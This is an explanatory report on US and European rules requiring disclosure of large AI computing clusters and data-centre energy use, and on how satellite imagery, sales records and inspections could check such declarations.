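| Trigger | Who reports | Does it cover a self-built data center? |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster above a certain size | The company that has the cluster | Yes |
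| A model trained with more than a certain amount of compute | The developer | Only indirectly, because the report is about the model |
| A customer's use of a cloud service | The compute provider | No, unless the law treats the company as its own customer |
| A building's power capacity or energy use | The operator or its utility | Yes, whatever the computers are doing |

The United States briefly had a legal duty to report large computing clusters. It ended in January 2025, and no federal duty has replaced it. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly concern AI models or energy.

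### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" (Federal Register, 2023). They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Because possession alone triggered the duty, it also covered companies that kept all the computing power for themselves.

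Commerce was supposed to define which clusters counted. Until it did, the order applied to any cluster that met three conditions:

- The machines were in a single data center.
- A network of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Their theoretical maximum was 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Because the third condition used the theoretical maximum, a cluster that sat half idle counted in full.

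The order separately required developers of powerful models to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the finished model, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model do harmful things). By default, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The two duties covered different cases. At 35% utilization, a cluster just at the threshold would take 33 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company willing to wait 90 days could do it with about 18,600 H100-equivalents, roughly 37% of the cluster threshold, and would then have had to report the model but not the cluster.

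The order also told Commerce to propose rules for a third duty, under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. On January 26, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the department was starting this process, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024). The order's default definition covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, so a slow run on a smaller cluster would have been exempt from this duty too.

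The cloud rules also applied only to foreign customers. Heim and colleagues proposed extending them to domestic customers who use computing power on the scale of the most advanced models.

### What 10²⁰ operations per second means

At the H100's 8-bit rate without sparsity, the threshold corresponds to:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s

50,500 × 1,454 W ≈ 73 MW of IT power

With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need about 103 MW. That figure depends heavily on the number format, which the order didn't specify. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* noted that companies couldn't tell which format to use.

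| Number format | Operations per second per H100 | H100s at the threshold | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.958 × 10¹⁵ | 25,300 | 37 MW |
| 8-bit | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 50,500 | 73 MW |
| 16-bit | 0.989 × 10¹⁵ | 101,000 | 147 MW |
| 64-bit | 0.067 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 million | 2,170 MW |

The last row is an unlikely reading of "for training AI", because developers don't train large AI models with 64-bit numbers, which are the usual basis for ranking scientific supercomputers. But lawyers could have disagreed about whether xAI had to report its first Colossus cluster, one of the largest in the world, because the answer depended on whether they counted 8-bit or 16-bit operations. The cluster had about 100,000 H100s. Its speed was 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit, almost twice the threshold, and 0.99 × 10²⁰ at 16-bit, just under it.

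The words "single datacenter" were open to a similar dispute. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings at Google's Omaha site have 40,000 and 48,000 H100-equivalents. Both fall below the 8-bit threshold if each building counts as a data center, but together they are well above it if the campus counts as one data center and a fast enough network joins the buildings.

A threshold in operations per second also covers smaller and smaller buildings as chips improve. With 8-bit numbers, reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes 20,000 of Nvidia's B300s, which use about 45 MW of IT power. About 5,700 Rubins would reach the same threshold using 14 MW. The order allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the definition regularly. Without updates, a rule written for a handful of giant clusters would eventually apply to many ordinary data centers.

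### The Commerce Department's quarterly rule

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey issued on January 26, 2024. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models, so a company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own might not have received it.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system. BIS (2024) compared it to the bureau's long-running surveys of defense suppliers. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify BIS every quarter if it was acquiring or building a large cluster, or planned to within six months. A notification due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

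A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, which would have made it harder to report once and then quietly expand.

The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster:

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
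| Location | A single data center | No condition |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| A multiplication followed by an addition | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Number format | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Excluding sparsity removed one possible factor-of-two error, and the counting rule removed another. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which chip makers already count as two operations. A company that counted it as one could have built a cluster twice as large before reaching the threshold. But BIS still didn't specify whether to measure performance with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the first Colossus cluster would have remained a borderline case.

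Dropping the location condition would have mattered more for the largest developers. Under the order, a company could stay below the threshold by dividing its accelerators among several sites. Those sites could have counted as one cluster under the proposal if the connection between them was fast enough, although a company might have argued that a long-distance cable isn't "data center networking".

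The order required companies to report each cluster's location and computing power, the facts that outside analysts spend most of their time estimating. The proposal was weaker because its text didn't guarantee that BIS would ask for either. It listed four topics that BIS's questions had to cover: training activities, control of the finished models, test results, and other safety or national security matters. All four centered on models. The list wasn't exhaustive, so BIS could still have asked about location and computing power.

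BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, still objected to quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. At Colossus 2, IT power almost quadrupled between January and June 2026, so annual reporting could have left most of that growth unreported for months.

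None of this information would have reached the public. BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. The act forbids officials to publish confidential answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. Aaron Holmes filed a public records request for the earlier reports with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency. Holmes's request page, *AI disclosures*, lists the request as awaiting a response, which was due on August 20, 2024.

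### Revocation in January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

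BIS never finalized the quarterly rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists it as proposed. The Code of Federal Regulations provides stronger evidence. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the regulations on industrial surveys, but on July 20, 2026, that part ended at 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

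The remaining sections include a general requirement to comply with surveys, so a future administration could send AI companies a one-time questionnaire about their clusters without first writing a new rule, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act's survey powers in force. Such a questionnaire would resemble the January 2024 survey more than a standing duty to report.

### State laws, the White House accord and the EU's AI Act

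In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which defined a computing cluster almost exactly as the executive order did, with at least 10²⁰ operations per second and a network of over 100 gigabits per second. The bill would have required cluster operators to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Even if he had signed it, the cluster provisions would have had little effect on self-built data centers, because they applied to dealings with customers.

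SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026 and has no such provisions. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law doesn't require them to disclose where their clusters are, how many accelerators they have or how much power they use.

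SB 53 counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10²⁶. Even so, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold. Anthropic is still subject to the law if its largest models exceeded it, because one such model is enough. But a developer that trained only models below the threshold could own a gigawatt of computing power and have no duties under SB 53.

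New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which describes Illinois's SB 315 as a similar law with a similar starting date. Illinois will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). As in California, these duties cover frameworks and incidents, not inventories of clusters. An auditor might see records of a company's computing power while checking whether it follows its framework, but the audit requirement is not a duty to report them.

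The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Neither commitment involves disclosing clusters. The standards could in theory have auditors check records of computing power, but a company could still withdraw from the accord.

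The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering the quantity that outsiders find hardest to estimate. Developers must document the computing resources, training time and energy they used for a general-purpose model, with an exception for some open-source models. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They give the documentation to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. Like the American laws, the act covers model training but not a company's other uses of its accelerators.

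### Proposals for stricter reporting

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes requiring compute providers to report twice a year, to either BIS or accredited auditors, how many operations each cloud customer had used. Providers would calculate the operations in each job from the accelerators' peak performance, utilization and running time, then compare the customer's total with the accelerator-hours on its bills. This check is inexpensive because providers already have a commercial reason to bill for every hour. It doesn't work for a company's own jobs in a self-built data center, which aren't billed. At the Colossus sites, such a report would include Anthropic's share of the computing but could leave out everything SpaceX does for itself.

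The government could also collect information when it licenses chip exports. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). License applications could have given officials a list of large foreign buyers, but the rule would not have covered chips that stay in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that the government was still working on new export rules.

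A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. This limit is about 1/3,000 of the executive order's threshold at 8-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and need about 23 kilowatts of IT power, less than a quarter of what one modern AI rack uses.

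At that scale, governments can't rely on officials to notice who has failed to report. Scher and colleagues therefore treat mandatory reporting as one of many ways to locate existing chips, along with supply-chain records, intelligence gathering, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

### Energy reporting in Europe

The lowest threshold in force is in the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year, unless they serve only defense or civil protection. Five hundred kilowatts would support about 340 H100s. The executive order's threshold of 73 MW is almost 150 times higher. The directive's reporting duty applies equally to self-built, leased and rented capacity.

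Operators report to a European database, either directly or through a national system. The reports include the data center's name, owner, operator, location, installed IT power, total energy use and the energy used by its computers. With these figures, an analyst could estimate the number of chips without satellite images, a cooling model or an assumed PUE. The rules don't require operators to report what kind of accelerators a site has, so the largest source of error in estimates of computing power would remain.

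The public can see these figures only as totals for countries and the EU, because the Commission's 2024 regulation on the database requires the Commission and national governments to keep each data center's figures confidential. The directive also requires operators to publish information about their own sites, but exempts anything the law protects as a trade or business secret. A company that considers its power capacity commercially sensitive could use this exemption to argue for withholding it.

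Many operators didn't report at first. The Commission's first technical report on the database, in 2025, found that about 36% of the data centers that should have reported did so. The published totals may be misleading if those data centers differ from the ones that didn't report. The low rate is probably due more to new paperwork and thousands of small operators than to deliberate hiding, and the largest AI sites are hard for a national regulator to overlook. Still, it shows that a legal duty doesn't guarantee reporting when officials don't have their own list of who should report.

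### Energy reporting in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has no equivalent database. It collects annual reports from grid-connected power plants with at least one megawatt of capacity and publishes data on each generator. A data center's on-site turbines can therefore appear in a free public file with their location and capacity. Plants with no grid connection do not have to report, which is a serious gap for sites that start on their own gas turbines. Utilities also report their electricity sales to the EIA, but only as totals for groups such as commercial and industrial customers, without naming data centers.

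The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) has found it difficult to survey computing sites directly. In early 2024 it used an emergency procedure to start a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners. A mining company and an industry group sued, and within weeks the EIA agreed to abandon the survey and destroy the answers it had received. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and the area around northern Virginia. Pilots can show which questions operators are able to answer, but they don't produce a national list, and federal statisticians normally publish totals that don't identify individual respondents.

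States have imposed reporting duties mostly through their rules for connecting large customers to the grid. Texas's SB 6, from June 2025, requires customers with new loads of 75 MW or more to tell the utility whether they have filed a substantially similar request elsewhere in the state and what backup generation they have on site. The information requested in Governor Abbott's August 2026 audit is much more extensive and includes the identity of the customer who will use the power.

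The Texas threshold of 75 MW happens to be close to the executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a 75 MW facility has about 54 MW of IT power, enough for 37,000 H100s or 24,000 B300s. With B300s, it would exceed the order's threshold at 8-bit precision. Texas officials may therefore soon hold records on most of the new clusters in their state that the federal rule would have covered. But the records will describe electrical loads and customers, and the public will mainly get totals.

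## Reporting compared with outside detection

A reporting law would require the company that owns a cluster to disclose the facts that outside analysts now estimate. The case for it rests on three claims: the owner knows its accelerators, users and workloads; the government can make it share this information; and officials can catch and punish a false report. If all three are true, reporting gives a government more information than outside observation can. The third claim is the weakest, and outside observation is most useful for catching false reports.

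### What the owner knows

The largest uncertainty in outside estimates is the type of accelerator. The owner knows the type because it bought and operates the accelerators, so one line in a report would resolve this uncertainty.

Users and workloads are harder to report. SpaceX knows that Anthropic rents its accelerators and roughly how heavily Anthropic uses them, but only Anthropic knows what data it trains on and how it tests the results. A complete report on Colossus 2 would have to come from at least two companies. The law would also have to define what each figure includes. Anthropic's figure for training compute included reinforcement learning, but another company might leave it out.

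### What the law can require

The US government already has broad powers to demand this information. The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In principle, officials could enter a data center and count the racks if the inspection served the act's purposes.

Those purposes are the weakest part of the legal case for required reporting. The act concerns national defense, and the Commerce Department argued that military suppliers need reliable AI models. A company could argue in court that a permanent inventory of commercial clusters goes well beyond those purposes.

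Reporting also depends on continued government support. Executive Order 14110 was revoked less than 15 months after it was issued. A statute would be harder to reverse, and Europe's energy reporting doesn't depend on the US government, but a government can leave a law in place and stop enforcing it. Outside observers can work without government support, and Epoch AI opened its database less than ten months after the order was revoked.

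Reporting thresholds cause problems even under a willing government. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, Omaar (2024) objected that thresholds may miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Algorithmic progress has strengthened the first objection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. By that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

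A company can also divide its accelerators among sites that are each too small to report. The same paper considers a training run spread over 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each, and concludes that a state breaking a treaty could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more. Asking companies to report their total across all sites would remove the incentive to split accelerators up. A high enough threshold for that total would also exempt small open-source projects.

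### Catching a false report

Under the Defense Production Act, the maximum penalty for willfully refusing to answer is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Lying to federal officials is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a company hiding 200 MW would have spent about $5.2 billion on them. The fine is negligible next to that sum, though prison might worry the executive who signs the report. A listed company would also have trouble with its investors if the report contradicted its securities filings.

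Officials can't punish a company for leaving a site out of its report unless they learn of the omission, and the report itself won't show it. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise argues that under international agreements, inspectors can monitor only what the parties choose to show if nobody can find hidden facilities. Evidence of an omitted site has to come from another source, such as a supplier, a utility, an employee or an analyst with satellite images.

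### Costs, trade secrets and a list of targets

Companies have a serious complaint about reporting when their answers contain sensitive information. A competitor who saw the six-month plans required by the 2024 proposal would know roughly when the next big cluster would be ready, and a confidentiality rule can't guarantee that nobody will steal those plans. Companies also complain about the cost of reporting, but this is a weaker complaint because a few hundred hours of paperwork a year is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips.

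A regulator can reduce this risk by asking for less information. Outsiders can already locate most large sites and estimate their power, and SpaceX has published its own figures. A report limited to sites, accelerators and IT power would reveal far fewer secrets than one that included training plans.

The security objection to reporting is harder to answer. The 2023 order would have put the locations of the large clusters and the companies' security measures in one department's files. A foreign intelligence service that copied those files would know where to go and what defenses to expect. Officials could keep the files in separate systems, or leave the security details with the companies and read them there.

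Some governments would also refuse to list certain buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a register of all medium and large data centers would include some that run classified networks, and that most of the buildings on it would have no AI chips. The paper gives this as one reason to track the chips instead.

Keeping reports confidential protects the list of sites, but people who live beside a data center then learn nothing from them. Regulators could publish regional totals, or figures for each site after a delay. With either approach, Memphis residents would not have learned the number of turbines at Colossus as quickly as they did from aerial photographs.

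### For and against outside detection

Outside detection doesn't require the owner's permission, and satellite imaging doesn't require permission from the country being imaged. The results can also be made public. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that state governments and civil society groups use satellite images to check whether developers meet their legal obligations.

The main objection to outside detection is that its results are approximate and incomplete. This is a serious problem for a regulator enforcing a precise limit, but it hardly matters to a resident who wants to know whether a company has installed twice as many turbines as it admits.

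The work also depends on a few suppliers and funders. Epoch AI gets most of its detailed images through one reseller, SkyWatch. A satellite operator could raise its prices or refuse to sell, and the US government can restrict what American operators collect or release for national security reasons. Also having a European supplier, Airbus, gives some protection.

Funding affects independence too. A fellowship paid for the Federation's study, and its author had previously helped Epoch AI label satellite images. Two of the main public accounts of Colossus therefore share an analyst, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

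Public maps may also help attackers. Epoch AI's maps outline the substations, generators and cooling units, which are the parts a saboteur would want to disable. A hostile state has its own satellites and would gain little, but the maps could save a small group a good deal of work. Much of this information is already public. For example, MLGW marked two of the Colossus substations on a satellite image. Analysts could still omit or delay the equipment labels and publish their capacity estimates. Withholding the address would help much less, because a building that covers several football fields is easy to find.

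Competitors can use the maps to follow each other's construction, though they can already buy similar information from SemiAnalysis.

### Where observation ranks among other checks

How much weight observation deserves depends on what else is available. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. The checks have to establish that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centers or in hidden ones. They propose six layers of verification:

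- security features built into the chips, which record what the chips ran
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters, used together with re-running parts of the declared work
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with employees
- national intelligence agencies

Any one layer, fully implemented, would in principle be enough to check compliance, so the others would serve as backups. Baker and colleagues do not count satellite images, open-source information, suppliers' records or inspections for hidden clusters among these layers. They call these methods "merely supplemental" because each either covers too little or is too easy to evade.

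A developer could build a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. This might work, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could report the project. Satellite images can therefore be useful even when they show nothing, because a developer hiding from them has to involve more people.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the detection of secret data centers "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime", though it might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. It proposes starting with each country's own declaration and a registry of who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors would then visit the sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. With enough political will, the registry could be ready in under a year.

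Other proposals have similar priorities. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight, including these two. Seven include a chip registry, seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellites.

These rankings probably understate the value of observation for domestic regulation. Both papers assume a government determined to deceive another, whereas a company has investors, suppliers and neighbors it can't control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that focusing on data centers may be sufficient when the situation is less adversarial. The rankings also partly compare observation with equipment that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress.

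Whistleblowing and interviews can be used now, and many people know something about a large model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But future models may have fewer contributors as AI does more of the research, which would leave fewer people to speak up.

### Checking a declaration

Declarations and outside observations are most useful together. Declarations supply details that can't be seen from outside, and observations can be used to check whether the declarations are accurate and complete.

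| Declared fact | Evidence that can test it | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Location of each site | Satellite images, permits, utility records | Small or disguised sites |
| IT power | Cooling equipment, substations, meter readings | Differences smaller than the estimate's error |
| Number and type of accelerators | Sales records, inspection of racks | Accelerators bought through intermediaries |
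| Users | Contracts, bills, securities filings | Use by the owner's own teams |
| Workloads | Fast power meters, access to code, interviews | Training disguised as permitted work |

Sales records can reveal an omission without any images. Suppose a chip supplier delivered 300,000 GPUs to a company whose declared sites contain 220,000. The company has to account for the other 80,000, which might be in a warehouse, in transit, or in an undeclared data center. Analysts could then search for a building large enough to hold them.

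Baker and colleagues point out that publishing how a check works lets other experts test it but also helps cheaters defeat it, and they suggest keeping some details confidential. Epoch AI publishes its cooling formula, so a builder who wants to mislead analysts knows which equipment to hide.

### A site that declares 300 megawatts

Suppose a company declares 300 MW of IT power, and an analyst estimates from satellite images that the site's cooling equipment could support 500 MW. If the estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4, the range is 357 to 700 MW, and the declared figure falls outside it. Assuming that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, the gap is

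ln(500 ÷ 300) ÷ (ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28) ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

If a company accurately reported a 300 MW site, the outside estimate would be this high about 3% of the time. An inspector who checked 100 accurately reported sites should therefore expect two or three such gaps from estimation error alone.

Spare equipment makes an innocent explanation more likely. If the company installed 20% more cooling than it needs, the cooling it does need supports 417 MW, with a range of 298 to 583 MW, and the declaration falls just within that range. This correction may be too generous, because Epoch AI's error range probably already reflects some spare units at the sites it tested.

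The company may also have installed cooling for its next phase early, as SpaceX probably did at Colossus 2. It may have declared only the power of its servers, in which case the IT power is about 342 MW. Or the analyst may have misidentified the equipment, a mistake that once led to an estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building.

So far, the inspector can conclude that the site may have room for many more computers than the company declared, but not that those computers exist. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings by first asking for clarification, then carrying out a focused investigation, and only then considering more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. Here the inspector could begin by asking for the cooling units' model numbers and reading the labels on the machines. If the gap remained, the inspector would use the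 figures below, which assume B300 GPUs and a peak PUE of 1.4, to guide the investigation.

| | 300 MW of IT power | 500 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 420 MW | 700 MW |
| Typical average draw (60–80%) | 252–336 MW | 420–560 MW |
| GPUs | 133,000 | 221,000 |
| Racks of 72 GPUs | about 1,850 | about 3,080 |
| Cost of servers and networks | $7.8 billion | $13 billion |

If the site ever drew much more than 420 MW, including any power it generated itself, the declaration would be very hard to defend. A low reading wouldn't prove the declaration true, because a 700 MW facility would draw only 301 MW if it peaked at 43% of its capacity, as approved sites in Texas did on average in one month. Purchase records would be more useful, because the company would have to account for roughly $5 billion of equipment.

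An inspector inside the building could check whether the company's list of GPUs is complete by picking racks from the floor and looking them up on the list. If 40% of the racks were undeclared, ten chosen at random would all be on the list only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Starting from the list and finding those GPUs in the building would confirm that they exist, but it couldn't reveal any that are missing from the list.

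On-site inspection works only if the inspector can enter every room. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their designs during construction to check for hidden rooms.

Even a declaration that matches the images could be too low. If the analyst had estimated 300 MW, the true figure could still be 420 MW, at the top of the 80% range. The extra 120 MW would power about 53,000 B300s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks at 35% utilization. An inspector with only the cooling estimate would have no reason to ask about the extra chips.
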